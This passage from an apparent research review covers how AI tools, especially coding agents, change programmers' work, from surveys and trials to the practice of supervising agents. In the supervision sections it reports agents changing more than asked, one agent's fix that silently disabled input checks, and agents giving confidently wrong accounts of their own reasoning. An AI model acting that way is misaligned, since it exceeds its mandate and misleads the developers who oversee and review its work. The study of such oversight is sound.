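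Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, with a correlation of −0.28, and tasks where they feared for their jobs, with a correlation of −0.22. Enjoyment accounts for about 8% of the variation. This may be an overestimate, because the survey had people think about enjoyment and job security just before they answered, which could have strengthened the correlation. When workers were at least moderately in favour of automation, their most common reason was freeing time for more valuable work (69%), ahead of the task being repetitive (47%) or stressful (26%). Workers in arts, design and media were far more reluctant than average, favouring automation for only 17% of their tasks. Several accepted help with organising their work but rejected any help with the content.

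Shao and colleagues also compared these wishes with usage records from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of its use in December 2024 and January 2025. This low share may partly reflect how few people work in those occupations, but it shows that what workers want may not appear in usage records.

People may not be able to keep the tasks they enjoy, because AI may take them over. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 US workers rate 171 tasks they knew well, then used a language model to imitate such workers and rate 10,131 tasks. They used a patent-based index to identify the tasks that AI could plausibly perform or greatly speed up. These tasks scored higher on happiness, freedom and creativity, while tasks less exposed to AI involved more personal contact and emotional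 awareness.

The results for happiness and freedom held when the researchers used only the human ratings, but the creativity result did not. The researchers also counted differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so the finding doesn't mean that AI threatens only pleasant work. The index measures which tasks AI could do, not which ones people have handed over. But if the pattern is right, workers who want to keep their favourite tasks will often have to decline to use AI where it is most capable.

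### What developers did in METR's trials

People give up nothing by answering survey questions about delegation. Economists often prefer to infer what people want from what they choose (revealed preference), especially when they must give up time or money for that choice. Two trials by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provide such evidence, although METR designed them to measure speed.

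For the first study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. METR paid them $150 an hour. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, which is the figure Wu and colleagues cite.

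Developers were free to ignore the AI when they had access to it, but they did so only about 16% of the time in the screen recordings that the researchers labelled. So they usually chose a tool that slowed them down. They thought it was saving them time, so they can't have knowingly traded speed for easier work, though some did say that working with AI took less effort. Some also said the experiment had led them to overuse AI. Becker and colleagues list trading speed for ease among the explanations for which their evidence is unclear.

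The second trial began in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were spreading among open-source developers. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero change.

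These estimates are probably too low, because developers had begun to avoid working without AI. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

This distorts the measurement. In an invented example, a developer has eight ordinary tasks, each taking 5 hours by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two long tasks, each taking 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, a saving of 50%. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, the trial includes only the other eight, which take 40 hours by hand and 36 with AI, a saving of 10%. The coin flip still makes the comparison fair for the tasks developers submit, but those tasks no longer represent their work.

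Unfinished tasks can add to the bias. Some developers were less likely to complete a task once they learned they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of these tasks. If developers abandon the longest ones, work without AI looks faster than it really is. Measurements of time spent had also become unreliable, because developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound but notes that the avoidance affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to quantify this error by filling in deliberately high values for the missing tasks and developers. This gives an overall speedup of 20%, which its author says is not a best guess. The first trial's 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how agents affect developers'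 speed now.

The second trial is better evidence of preference than the first, because developers gave up paid work to avoid coding by hand. But they may have been protecting their time more than their enjoyment. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. A submitted task had an even chance of being done either way, so it would take 11 hours on average and pay $550 at the second trial's rate of $50 an hour. Doing the same task with AI outside the trial would take 2 unpaid hours. By submitting it, the developer would therefore earn about $61 for each of the 9 extra hours, compared with about $183 at the first trial's rate.

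A developer who values an hour at $100 would have submitted this task in the first trial and held it back in the second, even if they felt the same about coding by hand. METR accepts that the lower pay probably contributed, but thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause. Either way, the missing tasks are mainly those on which developers expected AI to save the most time, which are not necessarily the ones they disliked.

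### Why people hand over work they like

In 2025, Microsoft developers identified with coding more than with any other task. One who did not want AI to write code said, "That's the part I enjoy". Yet in the JetBrains survey of mid-2026, agents wrote nearly half of developers' code on average. The respondents were different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone handed over a favourite task, but it makes it unlikely that developers in general have kept coding for themselves. Wu and colleagues found that agent users most often concentrated their prompting effort on writing or modifying code. When the AI company Anthropic studied its own staff, they said they would not have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with AI, so they might have enjoyed the rest.

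Employers are one reason programmers hand coding to AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research and company reports, says that the e-commerce company Shopify made AI use "a baseline expectation" for all staff. Teams had to show why AI could not do a job before asking to hire someone. Google's chief executive said that AI wrote 75% of the company's new code in 2026, with engineers approving it. In companies like these, heavy use of AI for coding is weak evidence that programmers wanted to give coding up. Ranjit and colleagues make a similar point about other occupations, where managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks to automate before workers have a say.

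Better models could also change which tasks programmers keep. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. The developers used agents for simple, repetitive work and for setting up a program's basic structure, but not for complex tasks or core business logic, the code that applies a company's own rules. In the shop's case, this would include the rules for refunds. They generally enjoyed working with agents, so dislike of the tools doesn't explain why they kept these tasks. Microsoft developers kept system design partly because AI lacked the necessary knowledge of their systems. If a programmer keeps a task because the AI does it badly, a better model removes that reason, even if the programmer enjoys the work.

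Developers may also change which tasks they attempt. Some told METR that with agents they chose different types of work to suit what AI does well. A fixed list of tasks that people want to keep therefore soon goes out of date. *You Shall Not Pass!* finds that the limits developers set also vary with their experience of AI and their tolerance for risk, and warns that the next model release may shift them again.

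Mentoring may stay with people for longer. Microsoft developers often identified with it and wanted little AI support. They said that new colleagues need to form relationships with the team and that mentors learn from teaching, and better AI advice would not address either objection.

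## How assistants changed the division of programmers' time

Logs of programmers' work show how they spent their time once they had an assistant, which is more direct evidence than what they say they would delegate. Programmers using code completion still did the typing, and many typed more than before, while agents took over most of the typing.

### A natural experiment with free Copilot

GitHub began selling Copilot to the public in June 2022 for $10 a month. At the time, it only completed code. GitHub gave it free to some maintainers, the people who run open-source projects (projects whose code anyone may read and reuse). GitHub chose them by ranking projects with a secret formula and setting a cut-off.

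*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) used this cut-off as a natural experiment, with weekly records of 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024. Projects ranked just inside and just outside the cut-off are probably much alike, and maintainers couldn't see the cut-off, so they could hardly push a project across it.

The researchers therefore compared maintainers up to 100 places above the cut-off with those up to 100 places below it. They fitted a line to the data on each side, to allow for gradual differences between more and less popular projects, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

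In the first year, coding made up 44% of the average maintainer's recorded actions on GitHub, and project management 37%. Coding included uploading code, starting projects and proposing changes to other people's projects. Project management included handling bug reports and requests, and reviewing other people's code. Near the cut-off, free access raised the coding share by 5.4 percentage points, or 12.4%, and lowered the project management share by 10 points, or 24.9%. An action may take ten seconds or a day, so these shares are only a rough guide to how people divided their hours.

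Hoffmann and colleagues identify two changes behind the shift. First, maintainers worked more on their own. They uploaded more code directly, asked for fewer reviews and reviewed fewer proposals from others, perhaps because Copilot answered questions they would otherwise have asked colleagues. Second, they explored more, working on about 15 more new projects and in about a fifth more programming languages, and went back less often to familiar projects.

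Maintainers with newer GitHub accounts changed most. Their coding share rose by 11.2 percentage points and their project management share fell by 16. Among maintainers with older accounts, coding rose by 2.5 points and project management fell by 6.7. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the first group as having lower ability, and they found the same pattern among people with fewer followers, fewer achievement badges and less central roles in their projects. All four measures probably reflect experience and reputation at least as much as skill.

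### How far to trust the Copilot result

The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. Many maintainers never claimed their free access, and GitHub did not tell them they were eligible. During the first year, about 16% of those just inside the cut-off used Copilot at least once, compared with 10% of those just outside. If the whole effect came from the extra 6%, each of them would have had to cut their project management share by more than 160 points to lower the average by 10 points, which is impossible because a share can't fall by more than 100 points.

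Part of the effect may have come from colleagues' use of Copilot. The ranking applied to projects, so maintainers of the same project often became eligible together, and one person's use of Copilot could have reduced the questions reaching the others. The estimates are also less precise than reported, because the margins of error don't account for repetition in the data. The roughly 270,000 weekly records come from only a few thousand people, whose running totals change slowly.

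The effect peaked in the third quarter after launch, at about 10% more coding and 27% less project management, and later settled at about 2.5% and 8%. GitHub checked eligibility again after a year, which may explain some of the decline. The data covered only public projects, and 45.5% of Copilot use came in weeks when the developer had no public activity. Still, the effects were in the same direction under two other statistical methods and among developers who used a company email address.

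Logs from JetBrains' code editors also show that people who used assistants typed more. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 users of the company's AI assistant and 400 non-users from October 2022 to October 2024, when these tools mainly offered completion and chat. The number of characters typed per month grew by 587 each month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. Monthly deletions grew by 102 each month among AI users and by about 8 among non-users. AI users also switched back to the editor from other windows increasingly often, while non-users did so less often over time.

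These differences may come partly from how the researchers chose the groups. To count as an AI user, someone had to use the assistant every month from April to October 2024, but a non-user could have stopped programming for most of that time. AI users were therefore bound to look busier by the end. The logs fit the Copilot result but add little evidence that completion caused the extra typing.

### One developer's extra code becomes another's review

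How maintainers spend their time also depends on how other people use the tool. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft from a year before Copilot's technical preview in June 2021 to a year after. The preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The study compared changes in projects written mainly in those languages with changes in projects using others, such as Java and C++.

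The supported projects gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for review. Each pull request needed slightly more rework before it was acceptable. The work also shifted between people. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits (saved pieces of work) and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. The core contributors, the quarter who had been most active before the preview, made 19% fewer commits but reviewed 6.5% more pull requests.

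This can be consistent with the other experiment, in which maintainers coded more and reviewed less, because the two studies measured different effects. Hoffmann and colleagues compared people who got the tool with similar people who didn't, while Xu and colleagues measured what happens when it spreads through a whole project.

Suppose ten people work on an open-source tool, and one of them reviews all the changes. If only the reviewer gets Copilot, it might save two hours a week, which the reviewer spends on coding. If the other nine get it too, each may submit one more change a month that takes an hour to review. That adds nine hours of review a month and uses up all the time the reviewer saved. (These numbers are invented.)

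Extra reviews alone probably don't explain why core contributors made so many fewer commits, though. Before the preview they averaged 976 commits and 166 reviews a year, so the estimates imply about 185 fewer commits and 11 more reviews. To account for the whole drop, each extra review would have had to take as long as about 17 commits. Reviews may have become longer, or core contributors may have bundled more work into each commit or moved to projects outside the sample.

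The review result is also the weaker of the two. In the main comparison between core and other contributors, the difference in reviews was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers use. Xu and colleagues could not see who used Copilot, and projects in Python and Java may have diverged for other reasons. The study gives some reason to think that completion moved experienced developers away from writing code in projects where many others used it, but it doesn't show how far.

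### Who decides what when an agent writes the code

Agents now write a visible share of new code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 1,805 recent public pull requests on GitHub and found signs of an agent in 21%. This is likely an undercount, since people can use an agent without leaving a public trace. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering work, puts the share from autonomous agents at 48% among the companies that use AI most.

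Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what people do in sessions with coding agents. The company analysed about 400,000 sessions with its own agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model identified the meaningful decisions in each transcript and classified each as made by the person or the agent. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions concern how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

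On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The agent made the rest, so it helped with the design as well as the code. For the online shop's spreadsheet feature, the programmer would usually decide which orders to include and how to treat refunds, while the agent would decide which files to edit and how to write the function.

A typical session had about four rounds of instruction and response, and the agent took about ten actions after each instruction. It took 12 actions per instruction for people who seemed expert in the task, compared with five for novices. Expertise meant knowledge of the problem, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce could count as an expert without knowing the programming language.

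The kinds of work also changed between October and April. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%. Many users were not programmers, and new users may have brought different work, so individual programmers may not have changed what they did.

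The 70% and 20% are shares of decisions, and one decision about refunds may take longer than fifty about file names. Anthropic also left out sessions that ran without a person, in which people presumably decide less. The figures therefore describe well how people and agents divide interactive work, but they don't measure how many hours programmers moved from one task to another.

Research on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows a similar division. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of developers in 1,000 organisations, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. In nearly two thirds of first messages, developers asked the agent to write code. In the rest, they asked it to explain errors, interpret existing code or draw up a plan. Sarkar suggests that agents may shift programmers' work from typing code to instructing the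 agent.

RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that each standard deviation of extra experience raised the chance that a developer would send a planning message before coding by 1.6 percentage points and lowered the chance of asking for an explanation by 0.8 points. These differences are small, so most of the move towards instructing must come from the tool itself and would affect junior and senior developers alike.

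Developers rarely give an agent a complete specification at the start. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a study of 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which developers refined their requests as they went and also asked the agent to do work such as understanding and validating code. In another study, of 6,000 sessions, 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final commits. Counts of generated code therefore overstate how much finished work agents produce, and developers spend some of their time on code that nobody keeps.

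### Where the saved hours go

The most direct evidence on time comes from screen recordings in the 2025 trial that found experienced open-source developers were slower with AI. When allowed to use AI, which they mostly did through Cursor, they spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time prompting, waiting and reviewing the output. The trial was small, and agents have become much more capable since.

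Developers can spend a noticeable part of a session waiting for the agent. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real agent sessions, the agent worked for an average of 6.3 minutes after a request to write or change code, and 3.5 minutes after a request to explain or test it. A developer can read, start another agent or do nothing in that time, and the agent's log would look the same.

Larger datasets show that work gets held up between writing code and releasing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) linked the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers to records of their AI use. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Code completion raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But with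 all three kinds of tool, pull requests rose by 150%, projects by 50% and releases of finished software by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work needed at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra code could not replace any of that effort, and a higher elasticity means that it can do so more easily. If people put in no more effort at the later stage, even unlimited code can raise that stage's output only to (1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)) times the old level, where *σ* is the elasticity and *θ* is the percentage by which 1% more code would initially raise the stage's output. If *σ* is 0.25 and *θ* is 0.5, output can rise by at most 26%.

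Developers who want to release more software therefore have good reason to spend their saved hours on review and release. But the researchers measured output, not hours, so they can't show whether developers did this. People may also adopt an agent just as they start a large project, which would exaggerate the effect on commits. The researchers found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption, and such timing is unlikely to explain so wide a gap between commits and releases.

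Each review may also cover more code than before. Cursor reports that during 2026 AI edits per developer nearly tripled and the median pull request more than doubled in size. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), reviewing was the only one of six tasks on which developers reported spending more time.

The review work may again fall on senior people. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a survey at one company, found that 73% of team leads handled colleagues' AI-generated material, compared with 50% of others, but the leads reported no greater benefit from it. Respondents often used agents to work in unfamiliar code, to explore, or to do tasks they would otherwise have put off. The maintainers with free Copilot had also branched out, so this habit seems to have carried over from code completion to agents.

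### Email, documents and meetings

Office workers outside programming had a much simpler change in their week. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which summarises and drafts text in email, documents and video meetings and is a different product from GitHub Copilot. Microsoft's software logged their activity for several months before they got it and about six months afterwards.

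The table shows the effect of having access to the assistant, whether or not people used it, and the estimated effect on people who used it in at least half of the weeks.

| Measure | Before | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours, hours a week | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Time in blocks of 30 minutes or more without email, hours a week | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
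| Video meetings, hours a week | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Working in Word, hours a week | 1.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time from start to finish of a shared document, hours | 288 | −42 | −73 |

Regular users spent 31% less time on email but replied to about as many conversations as before. Documents that several people worked on were finished about 25% sooner, but there was no clear change for documents with one author. Workers were not the main author of noticeably more documents than before, so there is little sign that they took on new responsibilities.

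Meetings stayed the same length even though people used the assistant more in meetings than anywhere else. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, suggests that transcripts and summaries made meetings more useful, so people may have moved more work into them. Dillon and colleagues favour the explanation that people can change how they handle their own inbox but need colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. Time spent in recurring meetings hardly changed, which fits their view, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with the tool.

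Because access was assigned at random, the fall in email time is the firmest result on time use in this section. But the logs don't record what people did with the hours they saved. An uninterrupted half hour may have gone to analysis, a phone call or a walk. The tool summarised and drafted but did not carry out whole tasks, so the trial doesn't show how agents would change an office worker's week.

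### More coding, then less typing

There is moderately strong evidence that code completion increased coding among programmers who got the tool when most people around them didn't. The evidence on how large or lasting the increase was is weak. Core contributors to busy projects may have coded less as more code arrived for them to review.

Agents almost certainly move programmers away from typing, since they wrote nearly half of developers' code on average in JetBrains' mid-2026 survey. It is less clear what programmers do instead. The session records show them planning and instructing, and the small trial with screen recordings also shows them waiting and reviewing, but no large study has logged programmers' hours on each task before and after they started using agents.

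The two shifts also overlap because researchers count different things as coding. Hoffmann and colleagues counted every upload of code, which made sense when a person had typed most of it. If they repeated the study with agents, a programmer who uploaded ten features written by an agent would appear to be coding more. To measure how programmers' work had changed, researchers would have to record separately what the person typed, what the agent wrote, and how long the person spent reading the agent's code.

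## What supervising a coding agent consists of

Session records show programmers planning work and instructing agents, but not what they need to know to do this well or why it can tire them. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* includes among its themes a move "from doing to supervising AI-generated code". Delegating the online shop's spreadsheet feature to an agent illustrates what this supervision involves.

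### The stages of supervision

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers, all with at least three years of professional or research experience, use agents on their own projects. The developers thought aloud while working for about 40 minutes, then drew diagrams of how they supervised the agents. From the diagrams and recordings, the researchers identified seven stages of supervision.

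| Stage | What the developer does | What usually comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the criteria for success | The agent starts work |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes | Review, or a new plan if the work has gone badly wrong |
| Wait | Does something else while the agent works | Review |
| Review | Compares the finished work with what they wanted | Acceptance or correction |
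| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | The agent works again, then another review |
| Manual fix | Corrects the work by hand | Another review |
| Update assets (optional) | Records lessons for the agent to use in later tasks | The next plan |

Park and colleagues started from a framework by Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. Its five stages are plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Sheridan's operator makes a plan and then translates it into commands. A coding agent can act on a plan stated in ordinary language, so developers mostly teach it only when something needs correcting. Park and colleagues also described waiting as a separate stage, because agents can work for long periods without the developer.

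The developers saw Sheridan's framework before drawing their diagrams, so it may have influenced how they divided up their work. The last sessions revealed no new stages, but 40 minutes is too short to show how someone supervises a project over several weeks.

The researchers then used the seven stages to analyse 102 Reddit threads, with 12,912 comments, from mid-May to mid-August 2026. They chose threads in which a language model had found the most passages about supervision. The threads are a good source of methods that developers have tried, but they can't show how common these methods are or how well they work.

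### Stating the goal and the limits

For the spreadsheet feature, a plan might require a separate row for each refund, forbid changes to the payment code, and name the tests that the finished work must pass. One developer in the study usually writes down the current situation, the criteria for success and the things to watch out for.

To write such a plan, the programmer needs to understand the shop's business and the code that the feature affects. They also have to notice which requirements they take for granted. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews suggest that a human colleague can infer an unstated requirement, such as security, more easily than an agent can.

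An agent may also follow a plan too literally. One developer gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent might write code for that particular stop, when the developer wanted a general setting for how long any stop lasts. Adding detail helps, but developers often don't know in advance how much an agent needs.

Developers can also limit the agent through its settings, for instance by listing files it may never delete. Some interviewees spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the defaults. Either way, several felt they had little control over what the agent did.

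Knowing the problem well seems to help. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, people who seemed to be novices at the task reached a "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. A session counted as a verified success if a language model judged it successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. The comparison adjusts for the type and value of the work. But a model also judged people's expertise from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made the user look more expert.

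### Watching the agent and stepping in

While the agent works, the programmer can watch it or do something else. One developer in Park and colleagues' study planned another task, and a second sometimes watched YouTube. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 agent users, 57% said they watched the output and intervened when necessary. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched, perhaps because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

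Developers differ widely in how much autonomy they give agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in reported autonomy, while differences between kinds of work accounted for only 2%. The rest may reflect individual developers' habits with particular tasks, as well as measurement error.

To intervene in time, a programmer has to recognise a bad approach before the agent finishes the work. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. At the shop, a typical case might be an agent that starts rewriting the refund system to add one column to a spreadsheet.

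An agent's own account of its work is unreliable. One interviewed developer thought the agent was wrong about its reasons around 10% of the time, and that it sounded just as confident when it was wrong. Others looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent midway did not always work, and one developer found it easier to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

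Developers also decide whether to let an agent run a command or open a file. Those who review code carefully may still approve these requests without close review. Among survey respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference was not statistically significant. Many of these approvals may have been reasonable, because some actions are familiar and carry little risk.

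### Reviewing, accepting and redoing the work

Review came up most often in the Reddit discussions. Park and colleagues marked 1,114 passages about supervision in their first 30 threads, including 366 about review, 204 about planning and 73 about monitoring.

A developer reviewing an agent's code needs to know what they wanted as well as what the plan asked for. One developer explained that a plan can't capture everything, so the agent guesses at the rest, and the guesses are visible only in the result. Code that does what the developer wanted may still be repetitive or hard to maintain. Developers on Reddit also read the code to keep up their understanding of the system.

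Trying out a feature reveals only some of its faults. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes problems in code that worked when demonstrated, including out-of-date software packages and a fix that silently turned off the checks on user input. Only participants who had set aside time to read the code caught such faults. One participant skipped a careful review after reading a confidently worded summary. Similarly, the shop's spreadsheet could download correctly even if the code had stopped checking whose orders it was sending.

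When something is wrong, the programmer can ask the agent to correct it or do so by hand. Small corrections are often quicker by hand. If the agent makes them, the programmer may have to review everything again, because it may have changed other parts of the code too. Suppose a full review of the spreadsheet feature takes 40 minutes. If the programmer sends the work back twice, the three reviews take two hours. (These numbers are invented.)

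Repeated corrections can also make the work worse, because the agent builds on its own earlier assumptions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 37% of respondents often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. Half said that, to avoid a slow rewrite, they sometimes accepted code without fully understanding it. And 46% worried that they would have to answer for code that they only partly understood or no longer saw as their own.

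### How developers reduce the work

Many developers in the Reddit threads put more effort into planning so that they have less to watch and correct later. Some have the agent question them until it has no questions left, or ask one model to write a plan and another to criticise it. They divide the work into small pieces and decide what counts as finished for each, for example that a particular test passes and the agent has changed only one file. One developer reported that agents given a good plan could work for days without interruption.

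Programmers also save instructions for later tasks. A programmer tired of explaining that the shop keeps refunds in a separate table can put this in a file the agent reads every session. One developer has the agent record every mistake it makes in such a file. Agents may still fail to follow these instructions during long sessions, so some developers add hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points. A hook can run the relevant test after each edit, so the agent gets any error message before making further changes.

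With good tests, programmers can check more of the code's behaviour without reading every line. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues argued that people would not need to look at the code at all if they could guarantee that the tests covered everything they wanted. But as *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out, someone then has to check that the tests reflect what people wanted, so testing may not reduce the total effort.

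Other agents can take over some of the monitoring and review. In the threads, one developer used agents to detect when another agent was stuck. Another had models from different companies check each other's work, because each model misses different problems. A third ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and unnecessary complexity, after a single general review produced generic advice. Developers who still review the result themselves can then concentrate on what the agents may have missed.

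These methods take effort to set up and maintain, and Park and colleagues did not measure whether they save time or prevent errors. They can also create false confidence. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues checked the agent's plan carefully and assumed the agent had followed it. Another felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers to the same prompt. Agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, but if the prompt leaves out a requirement, such as the rules for refunds, both agents may make the same wrong guess.

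### Close control in 2025 and what has changed

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* describes how closely experienced developers supervised agents between August and October 2025. "Vibing", or vibe coding, means trusting an agent's code without reading it carefully. Of the 13 developers the researchers observed, nine reviewed every change. Three others were working on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code, but closely followed the agent's decisions and checked what the program did. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly for explanations.

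The 13 developers usually gave agents only a little work at a time, with a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of at least 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once.

The 99 survey respondents rated how much they enjoyed developing software with agents compared with working without them. The average was 5.11 on a scale from 1 (extremely displeased) to 6 (extremely pleased), even though they felt they had to change the agent's code about half the time.

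This rating is probably higher than a typical group of developers would have given, because the researchers acknowledge that they deliberately selected people with a positive view of AI. They emailed 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, received 249 responses and analysed 99. The survey is therefore better evidence of how developers who liked agents used them than of how developers in general felt about agents.

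Since then, developers have had fewer individual steps to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check replaced step-by-step approval as the default on its individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. It also reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Before that change, new users already automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave the agent more autonomy, according to a report on Anthropic's usage data by The Decoder, a technology news site.

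Some developers now run several agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation within Microsoft who had a lot of experience with this. The interviewees' estimates averaged 45% of their coding time with several AI sessions running, 49% with one and 6% without AI. Because the researchers recruited people who worked this way, the figures don't show how common it is.

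The 2025 study acknowledges that better tools may have reduced the need to read code line by line, but it still predicts that production software will need human supervision. More recent studies support this. Developers increasingly let agents carry out individual steps without asking, but still put effort into the plan and the final review.

### A lighter workload with demanding supervision

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026 about how they felt about this work. The researchers recruited agent users through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Participants could receive $6.

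The researchers then discarded about two thirds of the 583 submissions:

- They removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated, failed an attention check or had similar problems.
- They removed 251 that took less than 13 minutes. All of these came from social media and referrals, where completion times fell into a fast group and a slow one.
- They reviewed 38 of the remaining responses by hand and removed seven.

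This left 124 of the 492 submissions from social media and referrals, and 79 of the 91 from Prolific. The time limit may have excluded some honest people who answered quickly. But it probably didn't produce the main results, because it removed nobody from the Prolific group, and the results there pointed in the same direction as in the other group.

Most respondents said that agents reduced their workload (83%), lowered the mental effort that tasks required (72%) and made coding more enjoyable (72%). Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half of all respondents both said that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five activities as this demanding.

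The activities that most often received these high ratings all involved keeping track of work that someone else had done:

| Supervision activity | Very or extremely demanding |
|---|---|
| Making sense of code that came from someone or something else, and checking it | 59% |
| Keeping up with what has changed in several files, sessions or agents | 58% |
| Not knowing for sure whether the result is right and nothing is missing | 57% |

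Developers who found supervision more demanding were often less satisfied with their work, but they did not generally enjoy coding with agents less. Finding it demanding to monitor agents during other tasks had a correlation of 0.34 with saying that agents had reduced satisfaction with the work. About a quarter of respondents said they enjoyed coding more with agents but were less satisfied with their work because of them. Someone might have fun building a feature with an agent and still worry about their job or feel pressure to keep up with colleagues.

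The survey can't show that demanding supervision caused the dissatisfaction, because people who were already unhappy at work may have found everything more demanding. It also included only current users, so the share who enjoyed coding more is probably lower than 72% among everyone who has tried an agent, including those who gave them up. The 72% can't be compared directly with the 2025 average of 5.11, because the two surveys used different questions and recruited different people.

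### Why less work can still be tiring

An agent can reduce the total effort of a task while making each hour more intense. Suppose that building the spreadsheet feature by hand takes six hours at an effort of 5 points an hour, or 30 points in all. With an agent, it takes three hours at 8 points an hour, or 24 points. The programmer can truthfully say that the agent has reduced the work and that supervising it is demanding. If they then spend the other three hours supervising a second feature, the day takes 48 points of effort instead of 30. (These numbers are invented.)

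The work is more intense partly because developers have to read unfamiliar code. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues compared it to reading someone else's handwriting, which is slower than reading your own. Another took a long time to work out how to change a font size because the agent had written the code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% had difficulty reviewing changes that were large or spanned several files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. More than two thirds agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produced.

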